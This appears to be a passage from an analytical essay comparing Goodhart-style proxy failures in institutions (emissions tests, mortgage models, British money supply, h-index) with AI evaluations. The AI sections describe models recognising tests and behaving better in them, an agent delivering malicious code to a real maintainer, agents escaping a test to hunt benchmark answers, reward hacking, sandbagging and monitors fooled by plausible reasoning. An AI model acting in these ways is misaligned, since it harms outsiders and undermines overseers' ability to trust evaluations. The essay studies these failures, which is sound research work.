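Rajan and colleagues conclude that about half the error remains after accounting for house prices, but that is half of the error left after refitting. Only about a third of the original error remains for 2005 and a quarter for 2006. Accounting for house prices made little difference to the errors for 2001 to 2004, when prices were not yet falling. The loss of soft information therefore explains the moderate errors in the early years well, while falling house prices explain a large part of the severe errors at the end.

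If borrowers also found ways to inflate their credit scores, those scores should have dropped soon after they got their loans. In a separate set of loans, such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model's errors were largest for those with low scores, so there is little sign that borrowers were exploiting the proxy. The proxy had worked partly because of lenders' efforts, and it became less reliable as those efforts stopped.

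The rating agencies were slow to respond. In November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%. For loans made in 2005 and 2006, the size of the cushion protecting investors in the top-rated securities from losses was almost unrelated to how badly the default model would underestimate losses on the underlying loans. Rajan and colleagues infer that the agencies either hadn't noticed that lending had changed or had chosen to overlook it.

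### The British money supply

Economists at the Bank of England hoped that the amount of money in the economy would be a useful guide to spending and inflation. A simple way to check is to calculate the *velocity* of money, which is national income divided by the stock of money. If velocity is stable, money and income move together. Hansard (1988), the record of British parliamentary debates and written answers, gives yearly figures for M3, the broad measure of money.

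| Year | Velocity of M3 |
|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.94 |
| 1971 | 3.20 |
| 1974 | 2.56 |
| 1975 | 2.98 |
| 1980 | 3.67 |
| 1986 | 2.64 |

From 1963 to 1971 velocity stayed between 2.94 and 3.23. It then fell by 20% in three years, rose by 43% in the next six, and fell by 28% in the six after that. In 1975 it was briefly back in its old range, so someone comparing only 1963 with 1975 might have concluded that nothing had happened.

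The Bank's economists had some reason for confidence in these equations. Goodhart and Crockett published the Bank's first estimates in *The importance of money* in 1970. In March 1972 their colleague Lionel Price concluded in a follow-up paper that such equations were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". But the M3 equation that Hacche later tested had already begun to fail in the last quarter of 1971, just after the banking reforms.

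Hacche called the shift "somewhat sudden", though it didn't affect every measure at once. The equation for households' holdings of M3 worked well until early 1973 and then got steadily worse. From the third quarter of 1971 to the first quarter of 1974, M1, the narrower measure, grew by about 20% while M3 grew by about 75%. M3 grew faster partly because companies could sometimes borrow from a bank and redeposit the money at a higher rate. They did this for profit and had no reason to care that it inflated M3.

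The government published its first target for M3 in July 1976, nearly five years after the equation began to fail. This order doesn't fit the popular version of Goodhart's law, in which a measure goes bad after it becomes a target. The finance minister, Denis Healey, later wrote that officials had worked to undisclosed targets since 1973, but that was also after the equation began to fail. Hotson (2010), who recalls the period as a former junior economist at the Bank, writes in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that officials knew from the start that they had no usable equation for M3, and wanted the targets mainly as a restraint on government spending.

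The M1 equations lasted longer and were still reasonably stable in the late 1970s. In 1977 the Bank proposed a target for M1 as well, which the Treasury resisted. The equations then broke down too, which Hotson attributes to structural changes, including a new practice of paying interest on current accounts. A colleague who updated the equations in 1982 concluded that they had become "useless for policy".

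The governor of the Bank of England said in a 1986 lecture, *Financial change and broad money*, that the relationship between broad money and incomes had become increasingly unpredictable since 1980.

But economists could also have been using the wrong equations. In *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, Taylor fitted an equation that includes the interest rate on new high-interest checking accounts. It shows no break after the 1971 reforms, and it forecasts well from 1981 to 1985. On this view, the demand for money remained predictable once economists allowed for the new accounts. This is a good objection to the claim that the relationship collapsed completely, but it would have been little help to a policymaker in the 1970s, who couldn't have known which new kinds of account would matter.

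People noticed this failure more quickly than the car and mortgage failures because the Bank already collected quarterly figures on money, incomes and prices. Hacche's paper came out in September 1974, three years after the reforms. By 1978 another Bank paper, *A transactions demand for money*, referred to the "apparent breakdown since about 1972" of the earlier equations as common knowledge.

### The h-index

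A scientist's *h*-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the measure in 2005, and universities and funders now use it in hiring, promotion and grant decisions. Its target is harder to define than road emissions or mortgage defaults. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) uses major awards, such as Nobel Prizes and membership in national academies, as a stand-in for scientific reputation.

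The study ranked 1,000 of the most-cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) by h-index and by number of awards, year by year. It measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ. If we ignore ties, this is the share of pairs of researchers in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no correlation.

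Among the physicists, the index correlated modestly with awards from 1990 to 2010, when τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36, but τ fell to 0.00 by 2019. Averaged across the four fields and two citation databases, τ fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

The main change in physics was the growth of huge collaborations that list every member as an author of every paper. Averaged across the highly cited physicists, the number of coauthors per paper rose from 78 in 1994 to 121 in 2004 and 952 in 2019. The h-index gives each coauthor full credit for a paper. Someone with 100 papers that each have 1,000 authors and 200 citations therefore gets an h-index of 100, while someone with 30 papers that each have three authors and 90 citations gets 30.

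Koltun and Hafner also tested a fractional version, *h-frac*, which divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. The first scientist's papers count for 0.2 citations each, so their h-frac is 0, while the second scientist's is still 30. Across all fields, the average τ for h-frac rose slightly, from 0.28 in 1989 to 0.32 in 2019. τ for the traditional h-index still fell when Koltun and Hafner excluded everyone who averaged more than 100 coauthors, so huge collaborations can't fully explain the decline. This suggests a broader change in how scientists publish.

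There is little evidence that scientists caused the decline by chasing a higher h-index. The index didn't exist before 2005, so nobody could have been under pressure to raise it for most of the period when it tracked awards. Some people may have joined large collaborations or added coauthors to raise their citation scores, but big experiments also need a lot of people, and the study doesn't measure motives.

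Another limitation is that Koltun and Hafner chose their researchers by citation counts collected in 2020, which favors members of large collaborations because they had accumulated so many citations by then. The results held for the less-cited half of the sample, but even those researchers were among the most cited in their fields, so the h-index may work better or worse for an ordinary candidate for a university job. In 1981, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already warned against giving every coauthor full credit.

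### Gradual decline and late discovery

The car and mortgage cases look more like gradual decline than sudden collapse. The emissions gap grew over at least 14 years, and the mortgage model's error grew with each successive year of loans from 2001 to 2006. The M3 equation failed much faster, within months of a rule change. The h-index in physics is in between, with 20 fairly steady years followed by nine years of decline.

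How soon anyone discovered a failure depended more on how often someone compared the proxy with the target than on the speed of the failure, which mattered little. The M3 equation failed abruptly, but the Bank documented the failure within three years. The emissions gap grew slowly and went without a systematic study for about a decade.

This supports the view that divergence is often gradual and measurable, but the mortgage case also shows why that may not be enough. A two-year default rate takes two years to observe. At the end of 2005, an analyst with complete records for loans made in 2001, 2002 and 2003 would have seen errors of 4.0, 4.7 and 5.0 percentage points. Extending that trend in a straight line gives an error of about 7 points for loans made in 2006, but the actual error was more than 25. By the time the records for 2004 were complete, lenders had made the 2005 and 2006 loans,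 almost half of the nearly 3 million in the sample.

Refitting the model every year would have helped, but probably by less than the table suggests. The refitted model for 2006 used the two-year outcomes of loans made in 2005, which nobody could have known in 2006, so an analyst at the time would have had to use older data.

### Incentives, ability and surroundings

The four cases fit the second step of the argument to different degrees.

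| Metric | Change in incentives | Change in ability | Change in surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions test | Mandatory limits with penalties from 2009 | Some new technology worked better in the laboratory than on the road | Air conditioning became almost universal |
| Mortgage default model | Lenders sold more loans, so they had less reason to screen borrowers | Little sign of change | House prices fell after the last loans |
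| M3 | Banks began competing for large deposits | The 1971 reforms let banks do more | Inflation and interest rates rose |
| h-index | Universities and funders adopted it after 2005 | No clear evidence | Research teams grew |

The car test fits the analogy best. Carmakers deliberately exploited it, and the reward for doing so grew. They presumably also got better at it with practice, but nobody seems to have measured this separately. In the mortgage case, too, the change in incentives is much clearer than any change in ability, since lenders had always been able to skip the interview. But lenders were saving money on screening and did not need to fool the default model. There is little evidence that anyone set out to exploit M3 or the h-index.

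Ability arguably changed more than this suggests. A lender can't sell its loans if there is no market for them, and before 1971 the big British banks couldn't bid for large deposits. If capability includes everything a person or firm is in a position to do, then new markets and looser rules increase it. Hotson describes an even clearer example. The Bank of England could hold down money growth by limiting how fast banks' balance sheets grew. In October 1979 the government abolished its controls on moving money abroad, and borrowers who had wanted credit all along could then get around the limits by going through offshore banks.

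This objection is fair, but it does little to make the cases resemble the feared AI failure. The people being measured mostly responded to new rewards, or did things that had recently become legal or profitable. No proxy failed because they had become much more intelligent and found strategies that nobody could find before. The cases are therefore better evidence about stronger optimization pressure and changing circumstances than about growing capability.

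### Metrics that did not fail

All four cases are on the list because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often metrics fail. That would require choosing a set of metrics before knowing how they turned out and then following all of them.

The need for data also biases the list, because researchers can document a slow divergence only if records of both the proxy and the target go back many years. The list therefore leaves out metrics whose targets nobody can measure, the kind that would worry Christiano most. Gradual failures might look typical partly because they are easier to reconstruct.

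Comparisons within each case avoid part of this problem, because they include measures that kept working. M1 outlasted M3 by about ten years, and h-frac kept tracking awards while the h-index tracked them less well. But h-frac hasn't been tested in the same way, since few institutions have used it to decide whom to hire or fund. If more did, scientists might leave deserving colleagues off their papers.

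The most reliable money equation Hotson remembers from the Bank linked demand for banknotes to consumer spending. The Bank used it to decide how many notes to print.

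## Whether AI evaluations keep working as models improve

Carmakers knew exactly what the laboratory test involved, so they could tune their cars for it. An AI model usually isn't told whether it is being tested, so to behave better in tests than in ordinary use, it has to recognize a test and act differently because of it.

A short formula shows why both are necessary. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *u* when it doesn't suspect a test and at rate *v* when it does. It correctly suspects a share *r* of tests and wrongly suspects a share *f* of ordinary tasks. If tests and ordinary tasks are otherwise alike,

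misbehavior in ordinary use − misbehavior in tests = (*r* − *f*) × (*u* − *v*)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of tests and 10% of ordinary tasks. If it misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does, testers will see misbehavior in 1% of cases and users will see it in 9%. The gap disappears if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, even if it is good at spotting them. The gap also shrinks if the model suspects a test almost all the time, because it is then cautious in ordinary use too.

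If the model recognizes every test and always behaves well during tests, testers find no problems, whatever the value of *u*. Passing is then as uninformative as it is for a system too weak to exploit its proxy. But a researcher who shows only that a model can recognize tests has measured just one factor in the product, and the other could still be zero.

### Does recognition grow with model size?

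Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for signs of test recognition inside models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used *linear probes*, simple checks on what information a model's internal state contains. Each layer of a model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for prompts that hinted at a test and prompts that suggested ordinary use, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction along which to score new prompts.

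They then scored 400 other prompts with known labels and calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary prompt. Guessing gives 0.5, so for each model they measured how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5. They report that this distance follows a power law, in which each doubling of model size multiplies it by the same factor. Evaluators could then forecast how aware a future model will be before anyone builds it.

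The evidence for a law is thin. The researchers left out Alibaba's Qwen family because of odd results and reports that Qwen models had already seen some benchmark questions in training. Their appendix shows that the Qwen models did not become more aware as they grew. The paper reports 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family. Only the Gemma 3 family has more than two sizes, and its largest model departed from the pattern of the others. One model's score also fell substantially when the researchers changed its chat template, the wording that wraps a prompt.

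The paper shows a smoothed trend line but doesn't give the exponent needed for a forecast. A power law also can't hold indefinitely, because AUROC ranges from 0 to 1 and so can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used much the same method on 11 models, including Qwen models, with more sizes per family. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from ordinary use.

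| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best probe's AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.87 | 51% |
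| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.69 | 52% |

As models get larger, the probe's score in the Qwen family rises, drops at 7 billion parameters, then partly recovers, while in the Gemma family it falls steadily. A Llama model with only 1 billion parameters has the highest score. When asked, that model did no better than guessing, though it gave a usable answer only 60% of the time.

Manek also checked whether Qwen's odd results arose because the questions were in its training data. When given the first 60% of a question, the models were poor at reproducing the rest, and the questions were slightly harder for them to predict than similar ones. Both results count against simple memorization, though the models may still have been trained on a lot of text about AI testing.

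Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, so both sets of measurements could be correct. But models' recognition of evaluations can't follow a universal power law if it falls with size in some families. Neither study covers the much more capable models that companies now sell, so a smooth rise might still appear there, but we can't forecast it from these data.

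### Information, statements and behavior

Even a perfect probe would show only that a model's internal state contains information that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The state probably also contains information about the prompt's language and length, and much of this information may never affect how the model treats the user.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, represented internally with what they wrote. In each model, a probe on the best layer separated benchmark questions from real users' requests with an AUROC above 0.7. The researchers then gave each model 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, collected three answers to each prompt, and had another AI model judge whether the answers showed any awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none, and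 most of the rest were weak or ambiguous cases.

The two measures also matched poorly on individual prompts. Their correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no higher than the correlation for a randomly chosen direction. A developer who reads a model's answers for remarks about testing could therefore miss a distinction the model makes internally.

The internal signal can still affect what models write. When Heidari and colleagues pushed models' internal states toward the test-like side, three of the four models mentioned testing more, and the judge's average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. They scored only what the models wrote about being tested, not whether the models became more honest. Such probes may also detect something other than test awareness, because benchmark questions differ from users' requests in topic, style and length.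 Heidari and colleagues built their probe from matched pairs of prompts to reduce this problem, but they cite Devbunova's warning that prompt format can produce similar results.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable. They cite a 2026 Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes to describe a new model and its tests. Their reference list has two, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the citation doesn't specify which.

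Unlike the rating agencies with subprime mortgages, the evaluator noticed that the proxy was failing and refused to rely on it. But it noticed because the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. A model that recognized tests equally often but didn't write this down might have received a normal assessment.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes how Anthropic tries to measure whether evaluation awareness affects its models' choices. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews transcripts from the company's audits, and an AI judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

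Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come closer than a probe's score to showing that recognition matters. But as cheema points out, the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. In the formula, *u* and *v* probably differ for these models, but we don't know by how much.

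### What the UK institute found

The most detailed evidence about behavior comes from the incident that Christiano described in his Toronto lecture. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against misuse for hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In the most serious run, the one with the malicious code, the model called the software project's maintainer a "persona".

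In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run for the institute without access to the real internet. Models on long tasks periodically replace their earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let Mythos 5 continue the task, and separately asked it about the situation.

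With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25. Five other models also attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would hurt someone, although for some of them the mismatch mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

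Asking a model about right and wrong is a common and easy way to evaluate it, but here the answers were a poor proxy for what the model did. The model could have learned to answer direct questions well without learning to apply those answers in the middle of a long, difficult task. It need not have recognized the test and adjusted its answers to look good. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this explanation, but say that to confirm it they would need details of how Anthropic trained the model.

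They then built 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
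| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a perfect score, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work, for example because it could not get past some technical barrier. The rate then rose to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think that greater capability might partly explain this rise and the similar one from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. If so, GPT-5.5's perfect score depended on what the model couldn't do, which is the problem the AI analogy warns about.

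The models differ in training as well as capability, which limits the comparison. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests. GPT-6 Astra correctly concluded in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that thinks nobody real is involved may attack more readily than it would elsewhere. In the formula, *v* would then be larger than *u*, and the test would make the model look worse than it is.

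The institute's researchers nevertheless advise evaluators to count bad behavior as evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 gave the same justification when its target was a real person, and its arguments were weak. It took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file.

### Why the newer Claude models attacked less

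The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5 looks like a success for training. When the newer models did not attack, they mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 was stopped mainly by practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the 225 replays of the original incident. On this reading, Anthropic found a problem and largely fixed it, much as people repair proxies in Christiano's story before the repairs become too difficult.

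But the newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of the runs. When asked afterward what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer Claude models gave that answer much more often. After reading transcripts from the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues thought this suspicion might explain part of Opus 5.5's improvement, since models that suspected an alignment test generally didn't attack. If so, some of the newer models' good behavior might not carry over to ordinary use.

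If Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks as readily as Mythos 5, suspicion could explain the whole drop in the attack rate to 0.3%. It would need to suspect a test in about 99.5% of runs if its suspicions were spread randomly, but in only about 60% if it became suspicious in exactly the runs where it would otherwise have attacked. The second case isn't far-fetched, because an alignment test is likely to contain an unprotected target just outside the rules.

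Suspicion of a test in half the runs could not bring the rate below about 10%, even if it always came at the right moment, so better training would have to account for the rest. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test can't settle the matter, though. Heidari and colleagues found that models can represent the difference between tests and ordinary use without writing about it, so the count may be too low. Anthropic's figure of 35% for Mythos 5.1 doesn't settle it either, because it comes from audits of other situations.

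According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness explains the improvement. The institute's researchers say they can't confidently credit the drop to better alignment, which seems right on this evidence. They don't claim that awareness explains the whole drop.

A more direct experiment would suppress the internal signal that separates tests from ordinary use and then repeat the same challenges. If Mythos 5.1 still hardly ever attacked, that would be good evidence that training had worked. Heidari and colleagues cite earlier work by Hua and others in which changing a model's internal state made it behave more as it would in ordinary use. Outsiders usually can't change a commercial model's internal state, but its developer can.

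Another option is to monitor what models do in ordinary use, which comes closest to measuring the target directly. But this check is only as reliable as the monitor, which is itself a proxy. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the system that checks transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the problem because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues worry that such reasoning could make future models harder to monitor.

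### When the risk is low because models are limited

METR judged that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it based this judgment on narrow evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

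Their reason matters more for the analogy than the rating does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of having dangerous aims, a 1% chance of being capable enough to act on them, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. Now suppose a successor has the same chance of dangerous aims and faces the same safeguards, but has a 50% chance of being capable enough. The risk rises to 2.5%, 50 times higher, even though tests of the model's aims and safeguards would give the same results as before.

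If the risk were low because developers had good evidence that the models' aims were sound, greater capability would matter much less. If the chance of dangerous aims were 0.1% and the successor's other numbers stayed the same, the risk would be only 0.025%. METR instead judges that the risk is low mainly because the models' capability is limited, which fits the third and fourth steps of the analogy fairly closely.

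Anthropic's report relies partly on the same reason. Its argument about misalignment starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary with the same name as the document it discusses, notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

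One reason for hope is that capability is often easier to test than aims, so a developer whose case depends on limited capability can watch for the point where that case will fail. The carmakers' regulators had no comparable warning. But a warning only helps if someone acts on it in time, and there is already some disagreement about where the line is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public information, covers a separate danger, that AI will speed up its own development. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

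### Tests that wear out

The plan to watch capability depends on tests that still measure it, and many of these tests are becoming too easy. If one model solves 48 of 50 tasks and its successor solves 49, their scores barely differ, even if the successor is far better at harder work. This is called saturation. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, the company's best task-based tests of automated research are saturated, and the company is now less sure of its low rating for that risk. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) likewise warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

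A test can also become unreliable because its questions end up in training data, as was suspected with Qwen. A model that has seen the answers will score too high, even if it doesn't know it is being tested and has no aim that the test would expose. Faulty scoring is another ordinary problem, since a test that rejects correct answers can make a better model look no better than a worse one.

Saturation and exploitation lead to different kinds of mistakes. When a model gets full marks on a test meant to show that it can't carry out a dangerous task, developers know the test can no longer rule out the danger. If a model exploits an alignment test by recognizing it and behaving well only for that reason, the developers are wrongly reassured.

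Capability tests could mislead in the same way if a model deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer who judged the model too limited to be dangerous because of its low score would then overlook dangerous capabilities. Anthropic includes sandbagging among the threats in its risk report.

New questions are a good way to tell these problems apart. If a model had memorized the old ones, its score will fall on new questions of equal difficulty. If the old test was saturated, harder questions will separate the models' scores again. But if a model behaves well because it recognizes tests, new questions that still look like a test won't change its behavior. Evaluators would need situations that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, and these are harder to build for models that examine their surroundings closely. The UK institute excluded GPT-6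 Astra from its main analysis of the July incident because the model suspected a simulation too often for the researchers to trust the results. They are now trying to make their simulations more realistic.

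## Where institutions and AI systems differ

Regulators who doubt a laboratory result can test the car on the road, under the conditions they care about. Evaluators have no equally easy way to check an AI model that can recognize a test. But AI developers can do things that car regulators can't, such as running the same test a thousand times or retraining a model that fails it.

| Difference | Institutions | AI systems | AI proxies are |
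|---|---|---|---|
| What changes over time | Mostly incentives and surroundings | Those, plus capability | More fragile |
| Who optimizes | People who also want other things | Training that selects directly on the score | More fragile |
| Speed | Usually years | Often days or weeks | More fragile if the target is slow to observe |
| Copies | People and firms differ | Many copies share one flaw | More fragile, though one repair reaches every copy |
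| Informants and rivals | Employees, customers, competitors | Mostly outside testers | More fragile |
| Repeating a test | Rarely possible | Cheap | Safer |
| Looking inside | Interviews and documents | Internal states, which are partly readable | Safer |
| Correction | New rules take years | Retraining is much faster | Safer |
| Overseers | A few inspectors | Other models can check everything | Safer |

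### Capability and selection

In the emissions and subprime cases, incentives and surroundings changed much more clearly than anyone's ability did. AI systems face the same kinds of change while their capability also grows, and they can change their own surroundings. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its users do, so the data it learned from no longer describe them.

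Hanson would give growing capability little weight, since he expects smarter agents to earn only modest rents. Growing capability is also easier to notice than the changes that surprised institutions, because the developer knows when it happens. Investors in 2003 couldn't see that lenders had stopped screening borrowers, but a company that trains a new model can test it before release. Testing helps only if it covers whatever the new model can do that the old one couldn't, and nobody has a complete list of that.

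People usually want things besides a high score. A scientist with a low h-index may still refuse to sign a paper they didn't work on, out of pride or fear of embarrassment. Training, by contrast, makes whatever scored well more likely. Suppose a model uses a loophole in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and each training step multiplies the odds of using it by 1.1 because the loophole scores better than honest work. The model uses the loophole less than 10% of the time after 49 steps, but more than half the time by step 73 and more than 90% by step 96.

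This collapse was delayed without any growth in capability, since the loophole was available from the start. But training could reinforce the loophole only after the model had tried it. Capability still matters because a more capable model is likely to try more kinds of loophole.

The contrast between institutions and AI systems is not entirely clear-cut, because selection happens in institutions too. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that an imperfect proxy comes under pressure whenever incentives or selection depend on it. Tietge and colleagues point out that carmakers that report realistic CO2 figures pay more to meet their targets than carmakers that report flattering ones. An honest firm could therefore fall behind its competitors even if nobody in the industry became less honest.

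Training also doesn't turn a model into a perfect maximizer of its score. Maier and colleagues give three reasons: a model of limited size can't represent the ideal solution, the training data are a limited sample, and training stops before it finds the best version. One result is an image model that is meant to recognize insects but relies partly on the leaves behind them. Such a model could fail on an insect photographed indoors even if its developers had specified the goal perfectly.

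Maier and colleagues treat this as a second gap, on top of the one between the developer's intentions and the score. They argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization because nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful. Their claim is too strong for a single model with a trusted gold reward, where a few measurements can be enough to roughly forecast the peak. It is more convincing for a new model or for a target that nobody can score. John and colleagues also note that proxy failure is often only partial, as it was for the car test, so optimizing past the breaking point need not be disastrous.

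Overall, selection makes AI proxies more fragile than institutional ones, because training optimizes the score much more directly than a labor market or a car industry does.

### Speed and copies

The emissions gap grew by about 2 percentage points a year, so an annual road test would have caught it while it was small. The loophole in the example above took over within 100 training steps, but a developer who compared the score with a gold reward every ten steps would also have seen it happening. Catching the divergence early depends on how fast the proxy diverges from the target relative to how soon someone can observe the target.

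For some AI tasks, developers can observe the target quickly, by running a program on a complete set of tests. For others, observing the target takes far longer than training. A reward model can score a piece of business advice in about a second, but the business may need a year to find out whether the advice was good. By then the developer may have trained several more models on the same kind of score.

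Another problem is that copies of an AI model share the same mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 loan officers has an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding a rule. About ten will get it wrong, and their results will look odd beside those of the other 990. If a bank instead uses 1,000 copies of one AI model that has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the rule, the expected number of mistaken copies is still ten, but in practice either all of them are wrong or none are. If they are all wrong, their agreement looks reassuring. Neth makes the related point that a proxy failure matters much more in a system people use worldwide than in one person's decisions.

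Different models can share a flaw as well. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this *chain of thought* for signs of cheating. This check is less useful if training has rewarded reasoning that merely looks good. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The same technical error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. Comparing the three models might not have revealed it.

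Institutions can fail this way too, since every European carmaker took the same flawed test. Copies also have one advantage, because a developer can repair the model once and replace every copy it controls, whereas a bank would have to retrain its loan officers one by one.

### Who finds out

Many people had reason to notice that the car test was failing. Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap cost the average buyer of a new car about 400 euros a year in unexpected fuel bills. They also cite a calculation that 11 European countries lost about 10 billion euros in vehicle tax in 2016. Honest competitors were losing money too, and the engineers who tuned cars for the test knew what they were doing and could have reported it.

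An AI model can exploit a reward without accomplices, and the people it serves may have nothing to complain about. A user who gets a flattering answer, for example, receives no unexpected bill to alert them to a problem. Exploits that harm outsiders are harder to overlook. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

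Outside testers partly make up for the missing informants. Most public data on the safety of AI models come from their developers, but in December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models from rival companies. InternetUA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking. Across 25 scenarios, the cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

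A company near the bottom of such a list has a strong reason to either improve its model or show what is wrong with the test. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) asks whether this is the end of reward hacking. Another independent test suggests it is not. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still in development, whereas the two models tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. The tests use different tasks, so both results may be accurate, but neither estimates how often the models cheat in ordinary use.

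### What developers can do that regulators can't

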